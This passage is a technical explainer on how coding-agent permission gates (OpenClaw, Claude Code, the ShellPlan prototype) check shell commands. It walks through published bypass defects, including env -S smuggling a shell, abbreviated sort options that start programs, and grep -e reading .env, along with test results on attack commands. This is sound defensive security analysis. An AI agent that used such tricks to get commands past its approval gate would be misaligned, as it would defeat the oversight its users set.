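The loop removes the first two uses of `env` and stops at `env sh -c 'id -u'`. According to Miggo (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, the gate's shell check could then miss the shell wrapper. The allowlist check could still accept the remaining command because it began with `env`. The shell therefore skipped the required approval and ran whatever code it was given.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32023* (2026) rates the defect as medium severity, 5.9 out of 10. It affected owners who had turned on the allowlist and set OpenClaw to ask about commands that didn't match it. The rating also reflects OpenClaw's assumption that people who can send authenticated commands are trusted operators, and that approvals are guardrails for them. In version 2026.2.24, the developers made these commands require approval and added tests for the unwrapping code and the code that starts commands.

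The checker has to block any command that reaches the unwrapping limit, because the loop still hasn't identified what will run. The remaining argument vector may begin with an ordinary program or with a wrapper that leads to a shell, and an attacker can choose which by adding more transparent wrappers. Raising the limit from two to twenty wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could write a longer command.

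The limit keeps the work predictable and gives the gate a simple rule for unusual commands, though a loop over transparent wrappers would finish without it because each round removes at least one word. People rarely need long chains of wrappers, so asking about them causes few interruptions. In the pseudocode above, a limit of two would block `timeout -k 5 30 nice -n 10 rg needle`, because the loop would remove both wrappers but never check `rg`. The user would get a needless prompt, but no unchecked program would run.

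The defect also shows why different parts of a gate should use the same unwrapping result. The shell search and the allowlist check can apply the depth limit differently if each unwraps the command separately. If they share one result that includes `BLOCK`, neither can treat an unfinished analysis as an ordinary command.

### How Claude Code applies rules to wrappers

Claude Code uses text patterns in its rules, so it removes certain wrappers from a command before checking it against those rules. Anthropic lists `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`, the shell commands `command` and `builtin`, and `noglob` from the Z shell. The allow rule `Bash(npm test *)` therefore also matches `timeout 30 npm test`. Users can't change this list of wrappers.

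A wrapper's options can change whether it runs the command that follows. `command npm test` runs `npm`, but `command -v npm` only looks it up, so Claude Code doesn't strip `command` when it has the `-v` option.

Claude Code strips `xargs` only when it has no options. An allow rule for `grep` matches `xargs grep pattern` but not `xargs -n1 grep pattern`, where `-n1` tells `xargs` to add one argument at a time. Claude Code treats the second form as an `xargs` command, so rules for the inner program don't apply. This way, Claude Code doesn't need to know which `xargs` options take values.

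Claude Code is stricter with `watch`, `setsid`, `ionice` and `flock`. `watch` repeats a command at intervals, `setsid` starts it in a new session, `ionice` changes its disk priority, and `flock` holds a file lock while the command runs. A user might write `Bash(watch *)` to allow harmless monitoring, but the pattern also matches `watch rm -rf build`. Claude Code therefore doesn't let such a prefix rule approve the command automatically, and in its ordinary Manual mode it asks the user.

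The same restriction applies to `find` when its options run commands, delete files or write files. A rule such as `Bash(find *)` can allow an ordinary search, but not one with `-exec` or `-delete`. The user can still approve a specific command in advance with a rule such as `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. This doesn't work if the command contains `*`, because Claude Code treats `*` in a rule as a wildcard.

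Claude Code doesn't strip the environment runners `npx`, `docker exec`, `direnv exec`, `devbox run` or `mise exec`, so a rule for an inner command doesn't cover that command when it is run through one of them. But a broad rule for the runner can allow every inner command. For instance, `Bash(devbox run *)` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each allowed command that names both the runner and the inner command, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

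Claude Code strips `nice` but not `ionice`, although `ionice` changes disk priority in much the same way that `nice` changes processor priority. A designer can reasonably leave even a harmless wrapper off the list of wrappers to strip to keep the parser smaller, though users will then see more prompts.

### Why deny rules look further than allow rules

An allow rule should match the command inside a wrapper only if the wrapped command is still the action the user approved. A deny rule can do this for many more wrappers, because a forbidden program inside a wrapper is a reason to block the whole command even if the gate can't determine everything the wrapper changes.

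The best rule for unwrapping depends on whether the gate will use the result to allow a command or to deny it. If an allow rule for `rm` wrongly matched `sudo rm old.txt`, the agent could delete a file as root without asking the user. A wrong match by a deny rule would only block a harmless use of `sudo`.

Claude Code already made this distinction for assignments written directly before a command. In April 2026, it extended deny rules to commands run through more wrappers, including `env`, `sudo`, `watch`, `ionice` and `setsid`. Anthropic described the change as a security improvement. The same release stopped broad `find` rules from automatically approving `-exec` and `-delete`.

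The following table shows the result for rules about `npm test`.

| Command | Does an allow rule match? | Does a deny rule match? |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Yes | Yes |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Yes, because the variable is on the safe list | Yes |
| `FOO=bar npm test` | No | Yes |
| `env npm test` | No | Yes |
| `sudo npm test` | No | Yes |
| `watch npm test` | No | Yes |

Claude Code and OpenClaw now treat a plain `env` differently. In Claude Code, an allow rule for `tr` doesn't cover `env tr a b`, because `env` isn't among the wrappers it strips for allow rules. OpenClaw removes the plain `env`, then checks and runs `tr a b`. In both tools, an entry for `tr` isn't enough to allow `env FOO=bar tr a b`. OpenClaw's tests check that it denies this command when the allowlist is on and prompts are off.

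In both gates, permission for `rg` doesn't cover `sudo rg`. Claude Code doesn't strip `sudo` when matching allow rules. OpenClaw's February code blocks every wrapper it recognises except the four transparent programs and plain `env`. A version that doesn't recognise `sudo` as a wrapper looks up `sudo` itself, so an entry for `rg` still doesn't match.

Anthropic's examples of wrappers that a prefix rule can't approve include `watch` and `setsid`, but not `sudo` or `env`, so users shouldn't rely on Claude Code to make a rule such as `Bash(sudo *)` safe. It's safer to leave that rule out and approve specific commands instead.

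Looking inside more wrappers makes a deny rule more useful, but the rule still covers only some ways to perform an action. Anthropic warns that a rule for a program doesn't match when a command gives the program's full path or runs it inside `sh -c`, so it doesn't treat these rules as a security boundary. Similarly, `sudo` lets administrators allow all commands except a few named ones, but *sudoers(5)* warns that this is generally ineffective because a user can copy a forbidden program under another name.

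Other programs can also have the same effect as the forbidden one. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested this with 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that used the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They examined seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, writing and deleting. A language model proposed commands for each operation, and the researchers' software ran them in a sandbox to check whether they worked. Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists that blocked at least one way to perform it missed another.

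This is a strict test, since one missed command makes a list fail. It also assumes that anyone who blocks one way to perform an operation wants to block them all, though a user who denies `rm -rf` may be happy for the agent to delete single files. But Chen and Lin assumed that the agents matched every rule correctly, so the gaps they found don't depend on parser defects. A gate that finds the real program behind every wrapper will still let that program run if the denylist doesn't name it and another rule allows it.

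## Checking the arguments of a permitted program

Once a gate has found the real program, it still has to check the arguments, because they can make a program that normally only prints text write files or start other programs. For example, `uniq` removes repeated adjacent lines from text. With one file name it prints the result, but with two it writes the result to the second file:

```sh
uniq names.txt
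uniq names.txt unique.txt
```

If `unique.txt` already exists, the second command overwrites it. A user might allow `uniq` as a harmless way to inspect text, but a gate that checks only the program name will let both commands run. A better shell parser wouldn't prevent this, because the gate already parses the program name and every argument the same way the shell does.

### Ordinary options that write files or start programs

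Many other inspection tools can write files. `sort` normally prints its result, but its `-o` option writes it to a named file instead, and `git diff` has an `--output` option that does the same.

Some arguments make a permitted program start another program. `sort` uses temporary files when its data doesn't fit in memory, and its `--compress-program` option names a program to compress them. The `--pre` option of `rg` names a program to run on each file before searching it. `sed` edits text according to a short script in its arguments, and that script can also run shell commands and write files.

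These options make a program act as a wrapper, but a gate's table of wrappers is unlikely to include `sort` or `rg`. OpenClaw's *fix* for the `sort` option includes a regression test that checks that the gate refuses `sort --compress-program=sh`, which names a shell as the compression program.

A program can read options from outside its argument vector. The environment variable `RIPGREP_CONFIG_PATH` names a file of extra options for `rg`, so a gate that checks only the arguments would miss a `--pre` in that file.

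### Safe bins and their profiles

OpenClaw lets its safe bins run without an allowlist entry but limits them to filtering standard input, the text that a program receives from a pipe. The default safe bins are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. In `git log --format=%an | head -n 5`, which prints the author of each of the five latest commits, only `git` needs an entry.

Each safe bin has a profile that limits its arguments. OpenClaw gives this example for a custom program named `myfilter`:

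```text
minPositional: 0
maxPositional: 0
allowedValueFlags: -n, --limit
deniedFlags: -f, --file, -c, --command
```

A positional argument, or operand, is a word that is neither an option nor an option's value. This profile allows no operands, so it permits `myfilter -n 5` but not `myfilter notes.txt`. `tr` needs a higher operand limit because its operands are sets of characters.

The built-in profiles forbid options that would let a filter read or write files. For `wc`, they forbid `--files0-from`, which reads the list of files to count from another file. For `grep`, they forbid `-r`, which searches a whole directory, and `-f`, which reads search patterns from a file. They also forbid `tail -f`, which keeps waiting for more text.

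Counting operands isn't always enough, because an option can change what an operand means. In `grep SECRET`, the operand is the pattern. But `-e` also supplies a pattern, so in the following command the only operand is a file:

```sh
grep -e SECRET .env
```

OpenClaw's `grep` profile used to allow one operand, intended for the pattern. But when a command supplies the pattern with `-e`, `grep` treats the operand as a file to read. The gate therefore accepted a command like `grep -e PASSWORD .env` as a filter, although it reads a file where projects often keep passwords. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-32022*, the developers fixed this by reducing the operand limit to zero, so anyone who adds `grep` as a safe bin now has to use `-e` for the pattern.

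The gate also doesn't check whether an argument names an existing file. If it did, an agent could learn which files existed by trying names and seeing which the gate refused. OpenClaw's *fix(security): eliminate safeBins file-existence oracle* removed this leak.

A program without a profile needs a strict default. GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) describes how OpenClaw used to apply a permissive generic profile to any safe bin that had none of its own. If an owner had added `python3`, the agent could run any Python code by passing it with `-c`. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this by requiring an explicit profile for every safe bin.

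OpenClaw has also removed programs from its default safe bins, which included `jq`, `grep` and `sort` in an older copy of its source code. Owners can still add `grep` and `sort`, but the gate now always rejects `awk`, `sed` and `jq` as safe bins. `jq`, which processes structured data, can read environment variables and load code from other files, so a profile can't reliably restrict it to standard input.

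Owners can still put these programs on the ordinary allowlist, where an entry covers all arguments by default. An optional `argPattern` restricts the arguments with a regular expression. In an example from OpenClaw, the pattern `^safe\.py$` on a `python3` entry permits `python3 safe.py` but not `python3 other.py`. Without `^` and `$`, which mark the start and end of the text, the pattern would also match `unsafe.py`. A second `python3` entry with no pattern would still permit `python3 other.py`.

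For entries that owners write by hand, OpenClaw joins the arguments with single spaces before matching them, so one argument that contains a space can look the same to the pattern as two separate arguments.

### The long-option defect

OpenClaw's developers initially blocked dangerous `sort` options by name. OSV's *GHSA-4685-c5cp-vp95* (2026), published in February, reports that the gate had let `sort` write files through `-o` and `--output`. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026), owners who added `sort` as a safe bin were also exposed to `--compress-program`. The developers blocked that option too, but the gate matched only its full name.

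GNU programs also accept any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option, so `sort` treats `--compress-prog` as `--compress-program`. OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) explains that the gate compared each option with the exact forbidden names and accepted unknown long options with a value attached by an equals sign. It therefore accepted the abbreviation, and `sort` applied the forbidden option.

The defect affected owners who had added `sort` as a safe bin, turned on the allowlist, and set OpenClaw to ask about commands that didn't match it. One OSV record lists it as high severity, at 8.8 out of 10, and a second, *GHSA-7977-c43c-xpwj* (2026), lists it as critical, at 9.9.

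A gate has to expand a long option to its full name, as the program would, before checking it. GNU programs usually do this with the function `getopt_long`. A test in CentOS's copy of the GNU C library gives that function the abbreviation `--on`, which could mean `--one`, `--one-one` or `--onto`, and the function reports an error that lists all three. An exact name takes precedence, so `--one` is valid even though `--one-one` begins with the same letters.

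The following pseudocode expands the name, rejects unknown and ambiguous options, and then applies the profile. `table` contains every long option that the program accepts, including the forbidden ones.

```text
check_long_option(word, table, profile):
    name = part of word before any "="

    if name is in table:
        full_name = name
    else:
        matches = all names in table that begin with name
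        if matches does not contain exactly one name:
            return BLOCK
        full_name = the only name in matches

    if profile does not permit full_name:
        return BLOCK
    return full_name
```

The next table compares this check with the old method for some `sort` options. It assumes that the profile permits `--reverse`.

| Option | What `sort` does | Exact comparison with forbidden names | Expansion, then profile |
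|---|---|---|---|
| `--compress-program=gzip` | Uses `gzip` for temporary files | Block | Block |
| `--compress-prog=gzip` | Uses `gzip` for temporary files | Allow | Block |
| `--random-s=data` | Reports an ambiguous option | Allow | Block |
| `--reverse` | Reverses the order | Allow | Allow |

`--random-s` could mean `--random-sort`, which shuffles lines, or `--random-source`, which names a file to read. Blocking it doesn't prevent any working command, because `sort` would reject it too.

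OpenClaw's developers released the fix in version 2026.2.23. The changelog describes the fix as rejecting unknown and ambiguous abbreviations. The same change forbade `--random-source` and the options that choose a directory for temporary files.

Expansion is reliable only if the table is complete. Suppose a table contains the harmless option `--output-format` but not the newer option `--output`. The gate would expand `--output` to `--output-format` and permit it, but the program would match `--output` exactly and write a file. A gate can avoid this by accepting only full names, which would cause some unnecessary prompts.

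Abbreviations can also cause trouble without an attacker. *WL#6978*, a proposal to phase them out in the MySQL database's programs, warns that a new option can make an existing abbreviation ambiguous. A script that uses the abbreviation then stops working.

### Short flags

Short options, or flags, can share a word, so `wc -lw` means the same as `wc -l -w`. If a flag takes a value, the rest of the word is that value. These two commands look almost the same:

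```sh
sort -ro list.txt
sort -to list.txt
```

In `sort -ro list.txt`, `-r` reverses the order and `-o` makes `list.txt` the output file, so `sort` reads standard input and writes the result to `list.txt`. In `sort -to list.txt`, `-t` makes `o` the column separator, and `sort` only reads `list.txt`. A gate therefore has to read a combined argument such as `-ro` one letter at a time and stop when a flag takes a value. If it doesn't recognise a letter, it can't determine whether the remaining letters are more flags or a value.

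A flag's value can also be a file name attached to the flag, as in `sort -oresult.txt`. OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's gate mishandled attached values and could let an agent write arbitrary files.

The gate used to accept a group of unknown short flags if the group contained no wildcard. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) lists this among the causes of the `env -S` defect, and the fix made the gate reject such groups. One of the new tests checks that the gate no longer accepts `tr -S a b` as safe-bin use. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gate accepts common flags such as `wc -l`, `tr -d` and `uniq -c`, and handles a command with an unknown flag under the owner's ordinary approval settings.

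### Listing permitted options instead of forbidden ones

Let *O* be the set of options that a program accepts. If the gate has a list *D* of forbidden options, it lets through *O* \ *D*, every option in *O* that isn't in *D*. If it has a list *P* of permitted options, it lets through only *O* ∩ *P*, the options in both sets.

If the author forgets a dangerous option, the first gate allows it and the second blocks it. If the author forgets a harmless option, the second gate causes an unnecessary prompt. A new version of the program may add options to *O*, which the first gate will allow until somebody updates *D*.

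Li recommends specifying what a program may do, and applies this in ShellPlan, an experimental gate that parses a command once and runs the parsed form directly. ShellPlan specifies the options, option values and number of operands allowed for each of 20 utilities. For example, it allows `uniq` at most one operand, because `uniq` would write its output to a file named by a second. ShellPlan checks the arguments before it runs a command and again after expanding variables and wildcards.

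A list of options isn't enough to check `sed`, because its script can contain dangerous commands. ShellPlan uses GNU `sed`'s `--sandbox` option, which rejects scripts that run commands or read or write other files. It first tests the script on empty input, then adds `--sandbox` when it runs the real command. Because `sed` parses the script itself, ShellPlan doesn't need its own `sed` parser.

`git` also requires checking the repository's configuration, because settings there can make even a read-only command start other programs. ShellPlan compares these settings with a list of permitted ones before it runs `git`.

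### How eight agents handled dangerous arguments

Li tested argument checks with 55 commands based on manual pages. The policy allowed every program in these commands by name but prohibited writing files or starting unlisted programs. Li ran the commands in a container to confirm that each one broke the policy, and 18 did so by starting another program.

| Checker | Prohibited commands allowed, out of 55 |
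|---|---|
| Strictest of the eight agents | 9 |
| Agent with 15 hand-written guards | 20 |
| Other six agents | 39 to 47 |
| ShellPlan prototype without argument specifications | 32 |
| ShellPlan with argument specifications | 0 |

The agent with the guards had special checks for 15 programs and also looked for paths outside the project. These checks probably helped, since this agent allowed far fewer of the commands than most of the others. But it still allowed 7 of the 18 commands that started another program, while the other six agents allowed between 8 and 16.

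Li wrote the same policy in each agent's rule format, and some formats match only the start of a command. A rule that allows any command that starts with `sort` also allows `sort -o`, so some checkers were applying their rules as written. The results therefore don't mean that each agent had dozens of separate defects.

The prototype's result is the best evidence that parsing the shell correctly isn't enough. The prototype already parsed and executed commands the way ShellPlan does, yet it allowed 32 of the 55 commands. The finished version allowed none of them and accepted the four harmless test commands that its specifications covered. But Li developed both the specifications and these tests, so this result is weaker evidence about dangerous options Li didn't know about.

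### The cost of argument specifications

Somebody has to write a specification for every program and keep it up to date. As with `timeout`, the gate has to know which options take a value, or it may miscount the operands. For example, `uniq -c` prints how often each line occurs, and `-c` takes no value:

```sh
uniq -c names.txt counts.txt
```

If a gate wrongly parsed `-c` as taking a value, it would treat `names.txt` as that value and count only one operand. The command would then pass ShellPlan's limit for `uniq`, even though `uniq` would write to `counts.txt`.

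Li's first audit of the specifications found nine mistakes about which options take values. After correcting them, Li tested 1,213 options against the installed programs and found no more mistakes. This result applies only to the versions in the test container. Three commands in another of Li's test sets, for instance, used options that work on macOS but are rejected by the GNU versions.

Missing specifications cause unnecessary prompts. When Li replayed recorded work by coding agents, ShellPlan did not approve 221 read-only steps. In 68 of them, this was because it had no specification for `nl`, which prints a file with line numbers. Adding that specification would be fairly easy, but a team that uses many command-line tools would have to do this repeatedly.

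Argument specifications can't limit what a program does if its purpose is to run a project's code. `npm test` runs the test command defined in the project's `package.json`, and the Python testing tool `pytest` runs Python files from the project. An agent that can edit those files can change what the commands do without changing their arguments.

ShellPlan restricts which `npm` subcommands may run, but Li excludes `npm` and `pytest` from ShellPlan's guarantee about which files a command can write and which programs it can start. In one of Li's replays, the policy permitted `pytest` and ShellPlan approved 398 steps. Not counting routine updates to `git`'s index file, 44 of those steps had effects that the reference policy prohibited, and all 44 ran `pytest`. A user who wants an agent to run tests unattended therefore has to limit the test process itself, for example with a sandbox.

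## Running exactly the command that was approved

Even if a gate finds the right program and checks every argument, the agent can still run something else. Most agents approve a parsed form of the command but pass the original text to the shell, which may interpret it differently from the parser. An agent can avoid this by running the parsed form instead. OpenClaw's developers extended this approach to all automatically approved commands in February 2026, after two reports of a mismatch involving `env -S`.

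### The `env -S` defect

OpenClaw's regression tests now include this command:

```sh
env -S 'sh -c "echo pwned"' tr
```

`env` splits the quoted string into words and runs `sh -c "echo pwned" tr`. The shell prints `pwned` and uses `tr` only as its own name in error messages. An attacker could replace `echo pwned` with any other command.

The first advisory, in the GitHub Advisory Database, lists versions up to 2026.2.22-2 as vulnerable. In those versions, three parts of OpenClaw used different forms of such a command:

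| Part of OpenClaw | Words it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program lookup | The command without its wrapper | The program is `tr` |
| Safe-bin check | The program from the unwrapped command, the arguments from the original | `tr` has an unknown flag, `-S`, and two operands |
| Execution | The original command | `env` starts `sh` |

The safe-bin check allowed two operands for `tr` and let unknown short flags through, so it could accept a shell command as a set of characters for `tr` to replace.

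The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass via env -S* (2026) covers a related case where the user has put `env` itself on the allowlist. The gate could treat `env -S 'sh -c ...'` as an ordinary use of `env` and fail to detect the shell inside the string.

Both advisories rate the defect medium severity, at 5.7 and 5.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-31992* (2026) describes the attacker in the second case as an authenticated operator, but the advisory notes that untrusted content can also influence the command.

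### Running the plan instead of the original

In OpenClaw's repair, released in version 2026.2.23, the unwrapping code produces an execution plan. This is a parsed form of the command that the gate checks and the agent then runs in place of the original. For two of the earlier `env` examples, the plans look like this:

```text
env tr a b
    argv:           tr, a, b
    wrappers:       env
    policyBlocked:  false

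env FOO=bar tr a b
    argv:           env, FOO=bar, tr, a, b
    wrappers:       env
    policyBlocked:  true
```

If `policyBlocked` is true, the gate does not automatically approve the command, even when an allowlist entry matches. Otherwise, it compares the planned argument vector with the allowlist and the safe-bin profiles. The program name and the arguments now come from the same form of the command.

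On the machine that runs OpenClaw's central server, the agent still needs a shell, because a line can contain pipes and other operators. OpenClaw keeps the operators but replaces each command with the words in its plan. It puts every word in single quotation marks and replaces the program name with the full path, if it has found one. On a typical Linux system, `env rg -n needle` becomes:

```sh
'/usr/bin/rg' '-n' 'needle'
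```

The shell parses this new text, but the quotation marks prevent it from expanding variables, wildcards or substitutions.

OpenClaw already rebuilt safe-bin commands this way before the repair, but ran other allowlisted commands in their original form. If it couldn't rebuild a safe-bin command, it quoted every word of the original line and ran the result with a warning. Since the repair, it has refused to run any automatically approved command that it can't rebuild. The rebuilding code also reports an error if it finds a different number of commands in the line than the gate checked.

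Paired machines can receive a command as a list of words, called an argument vector, so OpenClaw can run the planned vector there without a shell. It does this when the allowlist has approved a single command that isn't a shell wrapper. If the plan contains no argument vector, OpenClaw refuses the command and reports an "execution plan mismatch".

### What the regression tests check

The new tests cover these cases:

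| Command | Permitted program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `env tr a b` | `tr` | OpenClaw runs `tr a b` |
| `env FOO=bar tr a b` | `tr` | OpenClaw denies the command |
| `env -S 'sh -c "echo pwned"' tr` | `tr` | The gate doesn't approve the command |
| `env -S 'sh -c "echo pwned"'` | `env` | The gate doesn't approve the command |

A second commit, OpenClaw's *test*, added the last case, which prevents a future version from treating permission to run `env` as permission to run whatever `-S` starts.

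In the first two tests, a stand-in for the function that starts programs records the input it receives. For `env tr a b`, the stand-in must receive exactly `tr`, `a` and `b`. For `env FOO=bar tr a b`, OpenClaw must not call the stand-in. A test that checked only the gate's decision could pass even if OpenClaw approved `tr a b` and then ran `env tr a b`.

The repair also blocks harmless commands. In the four older tests whose expected results the developers reversed, for example, `env` only sets or removes a variable before `printf` prints `ok`. Users who have turned prompts on can still approve these commands, but with prompts off OpenClaw refuses them.

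### When rewriting changes the command

Running a rewritten command adds a risk, because the rewriting code can make mistakes. In version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw changed some commands on paired machines after a person had approved them. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Node system.run approval hardening wrapper semantic drift can execute unintended local* (2026) rates this defect medium severity, 6.7 out of 10.

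OpenClaw was trying to make approvals safer by replacing the program name with the full path of the program. But it first removed any wrappers to find that program, and then put the path into the original argument vector. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25461* (2026) gives this example:

```text
Approved:  env      sh  -c  'echo SAFE'
Executed:  /bin/sh  sh  -c  'echo SAFE'
```

In the approved command, `env` starts `sh`, which runs `echo SAFE`. In the executed command, `/bin/sh` treats the next word, `sh`, as the name of a script file and passes it `-c` and `echo SAFE` as arguments. If an attacker had placed a file named `sh` in the working directory, the shell would run that file instead of the approved `echo SAFE`.

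The February safe-bin check had made much the same mistake by combining the program from the unwrapped command with the arguments from the wrapped one. OpenClaw can safely replace the whole argument vector `env tr a b` with `tr a b`, but replacing only the first word gives `/usr/bin/tr tr a b`, which has one operand too many.

In version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw fixed this by leaving the argument vector unchanged when a person has approved a command that contains a wrapper. One test checks that `env sh -c 'echo SAFE'` reaches the operating system unchanged, even when the directory contains a malicious file named `sh`. OpenClaw still replaces the program name with its full path in commands without wrappers. For commands with wrappers, the fix therefore gives up some protection against a changed program file to avoid changing the command.

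As a result, `env tr a b` can run in two forms. If the allowlist approves it, OpenClaw runs `tr a b`, which is what the gate checked. If a person approves it, OpenClaw runs `env tr a b`. In both cases, the executed command matches the checked one, provided the person saw the whole command.

After the same fix, OpenClaw still showed only `echo SAFE` as the text of `env sh -c 'echo SAFE'`. OpenClaw's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. A person might see `jq --version` in the prompt while OpenClaw ran `./env sh -c 'jq --version'`, where `./env` is a file in the current directory that an attacker could have written. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) rates the defect as high severity, 7.3 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.11.

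A command can also change while it waits for approval. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw prepares one plan for a paired machine before asking a person to approve it, and stores that plan with the approval request. After the person approves, OpenClaw runs the stored plan. If the caller has changed the command, working directory or session since the request, OpenClaw rejects it as an approval mismatch.

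Mismatches returned in May. According to Corgea, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.18 could approve a shell-wrapper command in one form, then rebuild and run it in another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) describes a defect very close to the one from February, in which OpenClaw could check the inner command while a transparent wrapper still ran. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates it low severity and lists 2026.5.26 as the first fixed version. An execution plan protects only the commands that OpenClaw runs from it, so any route that still uses the original words can reintroduce the mismatch.

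### Three ways to run an approved command

| Design | What the agent runs | Where a mismatch can arise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original text | The model's text, through a shell | The gate and the shell parse it separately | The gate has to refuse or ask about anything ambiguous |
| Rebuild and quote | New text made from the plan, through a shell | The rebuilding code can change the command | Wildcards and variables no longer expand |
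| Compile and run directly | The plan, through `execve` | The code that carries out the plan can depart from it | The developer has to reimplement part of a shell |

If an agent runs the original command text, the shell behaves normally and the developer doesn't have to write code to execute commands. But the gate has to recognise every command it might misread. In Li's study of eight production agents, 7 of the 17 root causes were differences between the agent's parser and Bash. One was a defect in a parsing library that two agents used. Because of it, both agents missed a second command, so explicit rules against that command had no effect. In a third agent, the gate correctly marked some commands as needing approval, but a later step let an allow rule override that decision.

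Simplifying a command before checking it doesn't remove the mismatch if the agent still runs the original. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that removes wrappers, simplifies quotation marks and decodes some disguised text. It then looks for harmful commands in the result, which Liu and colleagues call a "non-executed verification target". CARE returns a verdict and a record of its reasons, so when a command is allowed, the shell receives the original string.

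Running CARE's simplified command would be risky, because the simplification isn't meant to preserve everything the original does. It's meant to help CARE find disguised attacks, not to show that a command is on an allowlist. In a test of 549 commands, CARE detected 75.9 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9 percent of the safe ones. It denies commands it can't parse only if they contain a word or pattern associated with high risk, so it doesn't always fail closed.

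Rebuilding and quoting the command, as OpenClaw does, gives the shell much less to interpret. But quoting every word disables shell features that the command may depend on. For example, `rg TODO *.md` normally searches all the Markdown files in the current directory. If OpenClaw quotes `*.md`, `rg` looks for one file with that literal name. A comment in OpenClaw's earlier code warned that quoting everything could change how wildcards work.

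To support wildcards without giving the text back to a shell, the agent has to expand them itself. Li's experimental gate, ShellPlan, does this.

### How ShellPlan works

ShellPlan compiles a command into a plan with the following grammar:

```text
plan    = command
        | plan ";"  plan
        | plan "&&" plan
        | plan "||" plan
        | plan "|"  plan

command = assignments, program, arguments, redirections
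```

For example, consider this command, which sorts a file by a simple byte order and prints the first five lines:

```sh
LC_ALL=C sort names.txt | head -n 5
```

The plan is a pipe between two commands:

| | Assignments | Program | Arguments | Redirections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | `LC_ALL=C` | `sort` | `names.txt` | None |
| Right side | None | `head` | `-n`, `5` | None |

The program name has to be literal text, so ShellPlan can't compile `$TOOL build`. Arguments can contain variables, wildcards and command substitutions. Each substitution contains another plan, which must be smaller than the one around it. If a command starts with `env`, `timeout` or `command`, ShellPlan removes these prefixes to check the inner program.

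ShellPlan accepts the plan only if every command in it passes, including commands inside substitutions. The policy must permit the program, and the program can't be an interpreter such as Python. If ShellPlan has an argument specification for the program, the arguments must fit it. Assignments can set only variables for language, time zone and display. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect its output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. If any check fails, ShellPlan escalates the whole line to a person for a decision.

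To run an accepted plan, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts each program through `execve`. It carries out `echo` and `pwd` itself. It stops if an unquoted variable contains a wildcard.

### What the single-interpretation theorem guarantees

Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has authorised. The theorem has two parts, for a command string *s*:

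1. If ShellPlan can't compile *s*, or the policy doesn't permit the plan, ShellPlan starts none of the plan's commands and opens none of its redirection targets.
2. If the policy permits the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from the plan that has passed the runtime checks, or one of a fixed set of read-only checks on `sed` and `git`. ShellPlan never passes any part of *s* to a shell.

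The proof uses induction on the height of the plan. ShellPlan starts commands from a plan in only one place, and it reaches that place only after the checks. A substitution contains a plan of smaller height, so the same argument applies to the substitution and to every substitution nested inside it.

The theorem doesn't say that ShellPlan interprets *s* as Bash would. Li found a case where it doesn't:

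```sh
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, because `cat` reads the text from the pipe. ShellPlan gives `cat` an empty input and prints only `test=`. This defect could lead an agent to draw a wrong conclusion from the output, but ShellPlan still runs exactly the commands it checked. In an agent that passes the original text to a shell, a similar difference between the checker and the shell could let an unchecked command run.

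The theorem also covers only the processes that ShellPlan starts directly. A permitted program could start another program or write a file, so Li proves a second theorem about effects. It applies when ShellPlan has a specification for every program in the plan, and it depends on two assumptions:

- The inherited environment, the configuration outside the workspace and the system's programs are trustworthy. The attacker controls only files in the workspace and text that the agent reads.
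- Each specified program behaves as its specification describes. In particular, it interprets its options as ShellPlan expects and doesn't start other programs, except where trusted configuration tells it to.

Under these assumptions, the programs can write only to permitted redirection targets, apart from temporary files for `sort` and routine updates to `git`'s index. The only other programs they can start are those the trusted configuration specifies. If an attacker could replace `/usr/bin/sort`, the first assumption would be false and the theorem would no longer apply.

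Both proofs concern a formal model, so mistakes in the code could still break the guarantee. Li's first two audits of ShellPlan found 14 security defects, including ways to write outside the workspace through links. After repairs, a third audit ran 21 active attacks, and none caused prohibited effects under the read-only policy or the developer policy that didn't permit workspace writes. The audit found one remaining gap in the protection of Git's own files, which matters only if the policy permits workspace writes and somebody has prepared an unusual directory in the workspace.

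### How many attacks and ordinary commands ShellPlan accepted

Li tested ShellPlan under read-only policies on 4,174 attack commands, each of which had caused a prohibited effect when Bash ran it in a container. ShellPlan accepted none of them. The largest group contained 2,685 automatically varied commands, and the eight production agents each accepted between 3.6 and 48.7 percent of these. Some commands may appear in more than one group, so the number of different attacks may be lower than 4,174.

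Because a gate that refused every command would also accept no attacks, Li tested ShellPlan on 161 read-only commands from a separate collection. ShellPlan escalated 12 of them, and it accepted none of the 316 commands in the collection that weren't read-only. The two production agents that accepted the fewest of those 316 commands accepted two each, and they escalated 28 and 37 of the read-only commands.

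Li then gave ten language models the same 19 tasks, with different gates between the model and the shell. Nine tasks contained hidden attacks, six were standard development tasks, and four deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, but the model could try another command or use a separate tool to read files.

| Gate | Successful attacks, out of 90 | Standard tasks completed, out of 60 | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed, out of 40 | All harmless tasks completed, out of 100 |
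|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 |
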